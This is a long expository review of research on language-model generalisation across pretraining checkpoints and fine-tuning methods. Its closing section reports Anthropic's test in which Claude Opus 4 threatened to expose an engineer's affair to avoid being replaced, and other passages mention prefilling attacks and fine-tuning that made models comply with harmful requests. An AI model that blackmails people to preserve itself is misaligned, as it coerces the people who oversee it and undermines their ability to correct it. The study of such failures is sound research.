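Mayilvahanan's team also trained its largest models on only about 20 tokens per parameter. Watts and colleagues found that flat models have a much smaller advantage after short pretraining than after long pretraining, so fine-tuning the team's largest models might have revealed little. A developer choosing a learning-rate schedule for a small model trained on trillions of tokens would have to fine-tune or quantise the candidates before comparing them.

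## OLMo 3 checkpoints: generalisation that comes and goes during pretraining

Two pretrained models with almost the same benchmark scores can behave differently after fine-tuning. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring checkpoints from a single run can also behave differently before fine-tuning, on tests where a shortcut conflicts with the task. They mainly studied OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and repeated most tests on Apertus, another open family. The preprint dates from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

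### A shortcut inside the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose the prompt contains three solved problems: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. The answers are correct, but they also run 1, 2, 3. If the next problem is 68 − 60, a model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. The sequence is a shortcut, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

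The actual test has 32 solved problems whose answers run from 1 to 32, so the answer that continues the sequence is always 33. Wen and colleagues gave each checkpoint 494 questions, drew the examples at random four times, and compared the probability the checkpoint assigned to the correct answer with the probability it assigned to 33. Choosing between the two at random would score about 50%.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Since 0% is far below chance, the middle checkpoint must have favoured 33 on every question. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that each training step used about 8 million tokens, so these three checkpoints were spaced about 2,400 steps apart.

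Wen and colleagues call such switches mode-hopping. They also found them with five other kinds of prompt:

- **Flipped labels.** The examples call positive film reviews "negative" and the reverse, and the model has to follow the new rule.
- **Repeated answers.** Every example has the same answer, such as 83, but the question has a different one.
- **Surprising facts.** The examples are obviously true or false, while the questions are surprising truths or common misconceptions.
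- **Trick questions.** A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first.
- **Hidden identities.** The prompt lists 90 or more unremarkable facts about a historical figure, and the model has to work out who it is and answer further questions.

When the hidden figure was Adolf Hitler, the 32-billion-parameter model named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. On questions that needed a further step, such as who his doctor was, accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. But the test has only five questions per figure, so changed answers to a few of them could produce a swing that large.

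The switches also affected fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on code with security flaws, training that can make a language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

### Noise, metrics and unstable steps

Some variation between checkpoints is normal. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on the harder half of ARC varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. A swing of 81 points is far larger. Wen and colleagues also ran ten ordinary datasets through the same procedure, and accuracy stayed stable throughout pretraining. The film reviews are the best comparison because the models scored steadily with the normal labels and erratically with the flipped ones. Neither the texts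 nor the answer format can explain that difference.

Stable scores on ordinary tests do not show that a model keeps using the same method, because with normal labels it can reach the same answer from what it learned in pretraining or from the examples in the prompt. Some ordinary benchmarks also fluctuate. Ettinger and colleagues dropped yes/no tests such as BoolQ because models tended to alternate between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. On such a test, a small change in a model's bias can change many answers at once. The same is true of the number sequence test, because all 494 questions share the wrong answer 33. The test's design may therefore explain part of the size of the swing, but not why it occurs.

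Accuracy can exaggerate a change in another way, because it records only which answer is ahead. Wen and colleagues therefore plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the swings remained. This answers most of the objection, but a probability can itself change steeply. If a model considers only two answers, and d is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct one, the difference in probability is

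tanh(d/2).

As d falls steadily from 4 to −4, this difference falls from 0.96 to −0.96, and about four fifths of the drop happens in the middle half, between d = 2 and d = −2. Plotting d itself would show more clearly how sudden the underlying change is.

Another possible cause is the optimiser. Steps at the edge of stability can overshoot, so a checkpoint might have been saved just after an overshoot. To test this, the researchers restored the optimiser's state at a checkpoint and trained for one more step on randomly chosen pretraining text. The probabilities on their tests barely changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01, about 17 times the peak rate in OLMo 3's pretraining. A single step is therefore unlikely to have caused the swing. But thousands of steps separate the checkpoints, and by OLMo 3's published schedule the learning rate at 2.2 trillion tokens was still almost three quarters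 of its peak, so a one-step test could miss a slower drift in the weights.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints should cancel movement back and forth around a good solution. Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints at a time, which made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

They also looked for properties that would identify the good checkpoints, including a measure of sharpness and the gradient similarity that Chen and colleagues' Nexus method is designed to increase. For each property, they used the layer where it correlated best with performance. Average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers reached 0.4 when selected in the same way. Checkpoints that did well could have simple or complex internal representations, which counts against the view that simpler solutions generalise better.

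### How a source's share decides whether a model learns it

Wen and colleagues suggest that the swings come from competition for limited capacity between circuits, which are parts of a network that perform particular computations. In their account, circuits that copy patterns form early in training, circuits for more general methods have to compete with them, and the text in each stretch of training influences which circuits win. This is a conjecture, since they did not identify the competing circuits or measure the competition. In an earlier version, from May 2026, they wrote that the data "decides" which circuits win, while in the abstract of the September version they wrote "may decide".

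The idea draws on *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web pages from FineWeb-Edu. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens of the mixture, then had to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". The table shows its accuracy, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would score about 0.4%.

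| Biographies' share of the mixture | 10% to 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

The model learned almost nothing about these people when the share was below about 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached about 80% at a share of 40%.

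Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long as before, but accuracy remained near zero even after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The larger model did no better after four times the usual training and about 200 exposures to each biography. Above a share of 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed for a given accuracy, but at lower shares the training needed rose much faster.

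They explain the threshold as a packing problem. A model can store a limited number of bits, M, and a well-trained one uses each bit where it lowers the total loss most. Let r be the biographies' share of the mixture and p the frequency of any one fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit of biography lowers the total loss by r·p. The loss on web text follows C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, so each further bit spent there brings a smaller gain. The biographies earn a place only if

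r·p > (1 − r) · A · α · M^(−(α+1)).

When r is small, the threshold share is therefore proportional to

1 / (p · M^(α+1)).

The formula depends on model size. It leaves out the length of training because the theory assumes a model that has already trained for long enough. With the measured α of 0.283, a model ten times larger would need only about a nineteenth of the share. When Gu and colleagues tested the prediction with biographies of different frequencies, they found an exponent of 1.15 instead of the predicted 1.28, which would make the fraction a fourteenth.

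The formula also suggests that discarding some of the biographies can help, because each remaining fact becomes more frequent, which raises p. With 1.28 million biographies at a share of 20%, the 410-million-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.4%. When the researchers kept half of the biographies at the same share, accuracy on those rose to 37.5%, but when they kept 62.5%, it was only 1.2%. For real biographies from Wikipedia, they added short lines with only a name, birth date and occupation. When these lines amounted to 10% of the original text, the model learned about four times as many facts, and at 30% about twenty times as many.

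Thresholds apply to methods as well as facts. In one experiment, models calculated the slope of a line through two points, and accuracy again jumped at a certain share or model size. One model reached 60% accuracy after training on less than 5% of the possible problems, so it had learned a procedure that worked on new numbers.

Gu and colleagues expect a less abrupt change with real sources, whose facts differ in frequency and difficulty, but they think each fact still has its own threshold. Such thresholds are a problem for developers who choose a data mixture by training small models. The OLMo 3 team chose its mixture using models of 30 million parameters, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of the final mixture. A source can look useless in a model that small and still be valuable to one a thousand times larger. The team scored its small models by the probability of correct answers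 instead of accuracy, but Gu and colleagues found thresholds in the loss too.

### From a threshold to a swing

Gu's theory describes where a fully trained model ends up with a fixed mixture. It does not predict that a model will acquire a method, lose it and acquire it again while the mixture stays the same, as OLMo 3 does. The mixture stays the same because Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the main pretraining stage, in which the text arrives in random order. If the text causes the swings, chance differences between one stretch of text and the next must be enough to produce them.

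Those differences are small. Based on the published composition of the mixture, 20 billion tokens should contain about 14,000 documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and chance would typically change that number by less than 1%. For such small differences to matter, the model would have to be finely balanced between two methods, or a few particular documents would have to have a large effect.

Earlier findings make it more plausible that the model is finely balanced between two methods. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports that the loss on individual texts can rise and fall suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that on synthetic tasks, different random seeds could produce either steady progress or a sudden breakthrough. They attribute breakthroughs to gradual changes in the odds of two distinct outcomes.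 Successive stretches of OLMo 3's training might likewise push the model into one method or the other, but neither study tested this.

A small experiment by Wen and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that the text matters. They continued pretraining one 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on three selections of the original data and tracked its score on the number-sequence test. With randomly chosen text, the model kept switching between copying and arithmetic. It settled on copying when trained on text associated with copying in the original run, and on arithmetic when trained on text associated with correct arithmetic. The result supports their account, but they selected the text using the same test they used to judge the outcome, so the experiment does not show that the selected text would improve generalisation on anything else.

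There is some reason to doubt that it would. Scores on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels, SST-2 and IMDB, correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on sentiment and topic classification were almost unrelated. Only scores on paraphrases of the same dataset rose and fell closely together. A checkpoint is therefore not in one "mode" for every task, and text that stabilises one behaviour may not stabilise others.

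### What larger models change

Larger models resisted the shortcuts more often. On a letter-counting task where every example had the same answer, OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model scored near 0% throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model often counted correctly but could suddenly stop doing so. On the bat-and-ball problem, the smaller model mostly kept giving the intuitive but wrong answer, while the larger one began to switch away from it after enough pretraining. The larger model was less stable on these tests because it sometimes solved them, while the smaller model mostly failed. Wen and colleagues conclude that larger models still have these swings, but on harder tasks.

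The advantage of size also depended on extra compute. When the researchers compared models at equal training compute instead of equal numbers of tokens, the larger ones had trained on less text and were no more robust to these shortcuts.

Too little training probably did not cause the swings. The full runs used 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, and the swings continued after trillions of tokens. The drop from 81% to 0% came earlier in its run, at about 70 tokens per parameter, which is still more than three times the guideline. For this kind of brittleness, further training on the same mixture made good behaviour more common but not dependable at any given checkpoint.

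### Choosing a checkpoint before further training

Developers usually continue training from the last checkpoint of pretraining or mid-training. Wen and colleagues asked whether they could use their tests to choose a better one. They picked two checkpoints from the 32-billion-parameter model's training run, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly.

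They first fine-tuned both checkpoints on mathematics with worked reasoning and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%, while guessing would score 25%. They then trained both on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples. To test how well the safety behaviour held, they used prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer to a harmful request and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%.

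The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens also beat the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training on both measures. These two did better on tasks similar to the fine-tuning data, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have preferred the later checkpoints.

Learning-rate decay may have contributed. Under the published schedule, the rate was about a third higher at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion, and Yano and colleagues found that models pretrained without decay did better after instruction tuning. If decay were the only cause, however, still earlier checkpoints should have done better, but the one at 4.5 trillion tokens remained the best of several that Wen and colleagues sampled around the original two.

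A few checkpoints from one run cannot show how often the tests would pick a good starting point. The tests are deliberately simple, with short prompts and, in most cases, a fixed pair of answers. They take little enough compute to run on every saved checkpoint, but the evidence that they predict performance after fine-tuning comes from these two comparisons. Wen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning soon got shorter and the attempt failed, so it is unknown whether the better checkpoint would have kept its lead with that kind of training.

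## Fine-tuning: how it loses robustness and how to keep it

Fine-tuning can remove robustness that a model gained in pretraining, so a good starting checkpoint does not guarantee a robust final model. Early evidence came from *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned image classifiers on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and measured their effective robustness after every pass through the data. Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on ordinary test data predicts. In pretrained networks, it rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and usually fell back to about zero by the end. In networks that started from random weights, it stayed near zero throughout.

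At the peak, the pretrained networks correctly classified about 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong. Larger, more diverse and more difficult datasets gave higher effective robustness. The rise and fall appeared with several architectures, optimisers and learning rates, and also when the researchers trained only the last layer.

Accuracy on the shifted images kept rising while effective robustness disappeared. The finished networks were more accurate on those images than the networks at peak effective robustness, but no more accurate than expected from their accuracy on ordinary images. Stopping at the peak would preserve effective robustness but leave accuracy lower on both kinds of image. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping effective robustness high in networks with high ordinary accuracy, and none worked.

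### How a new output layer distorts old features

Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on shifted data outright. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with training only a new output layer on frozen features. It also tested training the output layer first and then fine-tuning every weight. The table gives average accuracy over six training sets and ten shifted test sets, along with accuracy on two of the shifted test sets. For DomainNet, the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. CIFAR-10.1 is a close replication of CIFAR-10.

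| Method | In-distribution average | Shifted average | DomainNet | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Last layer, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better on familiar data and 7 points worse under distribution shift. Most of that deficit came from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it trailed by 18 to 24 points. It trailed by 2.5 to 6 points on five other tests and was ahead on the two replications, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

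Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a network of two linear layers,

f(x) = v · Bx,

where B turns the input x into features and v is the output layer. For a squared error, each small step of gradient descent changes B in proportion to

v · (y − f(x)) · xᵀ.

A new output layer v starts with random values, so the error y − f(x) is large and the features receive large updates while v is still being learned. The factor xᵀ confines those updates to directions that the fine-tuning inputs cover, so the features keep their pretrained values in every other direction.

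An invented example shows the damage. Let the correct answer be 2x₁ + 2x₂, and suppose pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, which only needs doubling. In all the fine-tuning data, x₂ happens to be 0. Training the last layer alone sets v to 2, and the model is then right for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0.1 raises v and the feature's weight on x₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, they end at about 1.25 and 1.60. The weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model computes

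2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

It makes no errors on the fine-tuning data, but it underestimates the contribution of x₂ by more than a third.

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' one-layer classifier, the old weights also stayed the same in directions that the fine-tuning data did not cover. A two-layer network keeps its old features in those directions too, but the output layer that uses them has adapted to features that changed in other directions.

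Stopping early does not solve this. In the theory, when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, full fine-tuning does worse than training only the last layer throughout the run. In the experiments, the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for both methods. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer.

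Measurements of the features only partly support the explanation. In one animal-recognition task, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small because real shifted photographs share many directions with the training photographs. Full fine-tuning could also perform better under shift when the pretrained features were poorer.

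### Training the last layer first

The remedy that follows from this account has two steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained features and train the output layer until it fits the new task as well as it can.
2. Unfreeze everything and fine-tune from there.

In the invented example, the first step sets v to 2, which makes the error zero, so the second step changes nothing. In the animal-recognition task, the two-step method moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. It had the best or statistically equal best accuracy on all ten shifted tests. The two methods used about the same compute, and on ImageNet Kumar and colleagues made it exactly equal by giving each step half the usual number of passes. The two-step method did worse than full fine-tuning only in in-distribution accuracy on satellite images, where it scored 51.8% against 56.5%, perhaps because the pretrained features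 suited that task badly.

But a poor output layer cannot be the whole cause. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP already has a usable output layer built from its text prompts. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) started from that layer and fine-tuned all of a large CLIP model's weights on ImageNet. The model's average accuracy on five shifted test sets still fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

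### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves fine-tuning as it is and corrects the result. A developer saves the weights θ₀ of the original model, fine-tunes it to get θ₁, and then uses

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

with α between 0 and 1. The average is a single model of the usual size, so it costs nothing extra to run, and trying another α requires no further training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the coming shift.

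| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| Last layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% | 85.3% | 76.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% | 79.8% | 65.4% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 79.9% |

The averaged model beat both of the models it was made from on ImageNet and on average across the shifts. On six further shifts, including satellite images, wildlife cameras and neighbouring video frames, WiSE-FT improved on the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on the original task.

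Averaging helps partly because the two models make different mistakes. When only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, so the more confident model tends to determine the prediction. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, and the original model was more confident on the shifted images.

This argument does not carry over directly to a network in which every layer differs, because the network's output is not linear in its weights. If two networks are trained from separate random weights, averaging their weights usually gives a network that performs no better than chance. WiSE-FT works because θ₁ started from θ₀ and stayed close enough that accuracy remains high along the straight line between them. The reason it remains high is still an open question.

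The method also needs a θ₀ that can already do the task. CLIP can, but most pretrained networks have no output layer for the new classes. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) gets around this by training the last layer first and averaging that model with the fully fine-tuned one.

WiSE-FT also makes the choice of learning rate less risky. Two ordinary fine-tuning runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart under distribution shift, so a developer looking only at ImageNet would have had no reason to choose the more robust one.

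### Model soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version with the best validation accuracy and discard the others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup uses this procedure:

1. Sort the fine-tuned models by accuracy on held-out data from the original distribution.
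2. Start with the best one.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it there only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
4. Repeat until every model has had its turn.

The greedy procedure kept five of 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model. The model made by averaging those five scored 81.0% on ImageNet and 50.8% under shift, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single version. The uniform soup did slightly worse on ImageNet (80.0%) and slightly better under shift (51.5%). For a much larger network that already scored 90.7% on ImageNet, a greedy soup of 14 models added 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.6 under shift. Neither greedy selection used shifted data.

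Combining the outputs of the same models is an older technique, but every model then has to process every input. To compare the two, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for a pair of models mixed in the proportion α:

loss(averaged weights) − loss(averaged outputs) ≈ ½ α(1 − α) · (D − H).

H is the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models. If the loss dips between them, H is positive, which favours averaging the weights. D measures how much the two models' predictions differ on answers the averaged model is uncertain about, and it always favours averaging the outputs.

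Soups fail when a region of high loss lies between the models. This happened mainly after fine-tuning at high learning rates, which moved the weights far from their shared starting point. One such model can make a uniform soup inaccurate, but the greedy procedure leaves it out because its accuracy is low. The gains were also smaller for a network pretrained on a less varied dataset than CLIP's. On four text-classification tasks, the language model BERT gained between 0 and 0.7 points and T5 between 0.1 and 1.4. Unlike averaging the models' outputs, averaging their weights did not make confidence much more accurate.

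Researchers have since applied weight averaging to language models that reason in writing. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages an early and a late checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run. Late checkpoints are more often right on a single attempt, but their attempts resemble one another, so extra attempts help less. The averaged model kept the accuracy of the late checkpoint and the variety of the early one. Starting reinforcement learning from the averaged model gave higher accuracy with less data than starting from either checkpoint.

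### The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises

For language models, the main dispute is whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning better preserves robustness. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers it is given, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers it produces itself. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on two tasks, each with a rule that could be changed.

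One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test. The other task was to find a destination in a city by following directions. The model gave its moves as compass points in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. In both tasks the prompt stated the current rule, so the model had all the information it needed.

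Chu and colleagues first gave an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more supervised fine-tuning. On the text version of the navigation task, 80.8% of the model's moves under the new rule were correct before this second stage. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, and further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. In the card game, the success rate under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning. The pattern was the same in the versions with images.

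The collapse is more striking than the gain. An improvement of 3.5 points in a game that the model still loses 85% of the time is weak evidence of generalization. The navigation score may also exaggerate the failure, because a model that kept answering "north" when the rule required "left" would be wrong at nearly every step even if its route was correct.

Both methods trained the model on a single rule, so the sentence stating it never varied, and the model could ignore it and still answer correctly during training. The robot policies that Xing and colleagues trained on one camera angle per task could take a similar shortcut. However, lack of variety alone cannot explain the result, because it did much less harm under reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed the initial supervised stage to make the model's answers follow a stable format.

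### Forgetting and the distance from the old model

A model can also fail after fine-tuning by losing abilities it had before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two kinds of training in language models and robot models that had learned a new task equally well. Those trained by reinforcement learning retained more of their earlier abilities. The researchers relate forgetting to the distance between the old and new policies, where a policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. They measure that distance by KL divergence. In one common form, for an old policy π₀ and a new one π, it is

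KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) · log( π₀(y) / π(y) ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y to a question. Averaging over questions from the new task gives the distance, so a developer needs no data from the old tasks to calculate it.

Many policies can solve the same task, but some are further from the old policy than others. In an invented example, a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30% of the time and in wording B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. Two fine-tuned versions are each right 90% of the time. The first gives A in 67.5% of cases and B in 22.5%, which preserves the old ratio. The second learned from demonstrations written in wording B and gives A in 5% of cases and B in 85%. Both would score the same on a test of correctness, but their divergences from the old model are 0.75 and 1.40 respectively.

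Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it already gives. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the demonstrations, even if the model would rarely produce them itself. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is therefore biased towards the solution nearest the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it.

Studies disagree on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in Shenfeld's experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variance. Reinforcement learning again gave smaller divergences and less forgetting, but among the supervised runs a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

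*Retaining by Doing* also reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when it used answers that a model had produced during reinforcement learning. The benefit of reinforcement learning thus seems to come at least partly from training on the model's own answers, which supervised fine-tuning can also do.

Such comparisons also depend on the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that language models forgot more at high rates. The same happened in a tiny network, where large steps erased much of what the network had used only for the old task. Running supervised fine-tuning at a needlessly high rate would make the method look worse than it is.

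### When supervised fine-tuning does generalise

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some reported failures of supervised fine-tuning came from stopping training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no previous instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model had written the solutions with long reasoning, including false starts and checks, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

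After one pass through the data, the model's mathematics scores improved a great deal, but gains on other subjects were small and some scores fell. This reproduced the earlier finding that such training transfers poorly. With eight passes, scores on several other subjects first dropped, then recovered and ended higher than they started. Early in training, the model often explored useless paths and its answers became very long. They grew shorter as accuracy recovered. Scores also dropped at a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay did not cause the drop.

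The gain from more passes could have come from more training steps. To check this, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 640 and the batch size at 32. Eight passes through 2,560 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions in GPQA and 51.7% on programming problems, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8% and 45.4%. Repeating a smaller set therefore worked better than training once on a larger one, the opposite of what Kazdan and colleagues found for pretraining text. Long solutions may be too hard to learn from in one pass. A third run made eight passes through the full set in batches of 256 and did best, with 63.3% and 55.1%, but it processed eight times as many examples in total, counting repeats.

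More training eventually did harm. With 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate, scores fell on most subjects, mathematics included.

The table shows how the training data changed the final result, always with eight passes over about 20,000 examples.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME24 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
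| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems with human-written solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions were short, uneven in quality and sometimes missing steps. Training on them lowered all four scores, and more training brought little or no recovery. Several earlier studies of supervised fine-tuning used this collection. The arithmetic game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, contains almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on its examples helped with science and programming. Ren and colleagues infer that the model learned general habits such as backtracking and checking its work.

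Whether a model picks up those habits depends on what it can already do. On the same mathematics data, a 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and kept writing very long answers. Ren and colleagues think that weak models copy the length of the reasoning without its substance. Size is only one factor. A 20-billion-parameter model from another family started with lower scores than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and gained less from the arithmetic game.

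Training on long reasoning also made the models comply with harmful requests much more often. The increase was much smaller when the training data contained the same solutions without the reasoning. The trained models often produced justifications for complying, for instance that the request was educational. A rule-based detector found such justifications in 67.3% of responses after training with the reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before any fine-tuning.

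### Method, data or number of passes

The studies reach different verdicts partly because they kept different things equal.

| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: reinforcement or supervised | Model, initial supervised stage, training rule | Source of the answers; feedback on failed attempts |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: reinforcement or supervised | Performance on the new task | Source of the answers |
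| Ren and colleagues: many passes or one | Model, number of steps, batch size | Number of distinct examples |
| Ren and colleagues: reinforcement or supervised | Model, problems, batch size, number of updates | Total compute; help from a larger model |

In the last of these comparisons, supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues do not claim a general advantage for supervised fine-tuning, since the total compute differed and reinforcement learning depends heavily on how developers design the reward. The supervised model also learned from solutions by a model more than twice its size, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had only its own attempts to learn from.

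The same data gave opposite results after one pass and after eight, so the number of passes explains why long mathematical reasoning seemed not to transfer. It is a less convincing explanation for the collapse that Chu and colleagues observed. Their test changed a rule so that an answer that was correct in training became wrong, whereas moving from mathematics to science or programming does not contradict anything in the training data. A model that had learned the old rule more thoroughly might do even worse on their test.

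Differences in data explain more of the disagreement. With the problems and the number of passes fixed, changing the solutions moved the programming score from 20.4% to 55.1%, a larger range than most reported gaps between the two methods. Ren and colleagues also cite a 2026 workshop paper in which Hou and colleagues found that the source and composition of the supervised data can materially change the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies vision-language models, accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better but also attributes this to the data, and proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the supervised examples.

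The choice of method still matters because it usually determines where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers close to those it would already give, which appears to protect old abilities. It does not make up for narrow tasks. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with tool-using agents, it helped the model trained on broad data more, and the gap between narrow and broad training widened slightly. Chu's card game would be a good way to separate the remaining explanations. An experiment could train one model for several passes on long, checked solutions and another on its own correct answers, vary the value of the face cards in half the runs, and test all the models on a value absent from their training.

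## Claude 4 and alignment training: chat-only data and behaviour in agentic settings

Safety training is also a form of fine-tuning, and it can leave a model well behaved only in the kinds of situation it covers. The AI company Anthropic found such a failure in its Claude 4 models in 2025. In one fictional test, Claude Opus 4 had access to a company's emails. According to Anthropic's report, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Models from other developers also misbehaved in such tests. Anthropic calls the problem agentic misalignment, where "agentic" means that the model acts by itself with tools instead of only talking to a user.

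Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the behaviour to a gap in the training data. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for making the models harmless was ordinary chat without tools. Such data had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat. The blackmail test is a covariate shift from that data, because blackmail is wrong in both settings but the situation looks different and nobody asks the model to do anything harmful. Anthropic is reporting on its own models and training data, so outsiders can't easily check the diagnosis.

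### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues started with three hypotheses:

1. The safety training accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. Other parts of the training, such as those meant to improve the model's skills, had taught it something that generalised badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations outside its coverage the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

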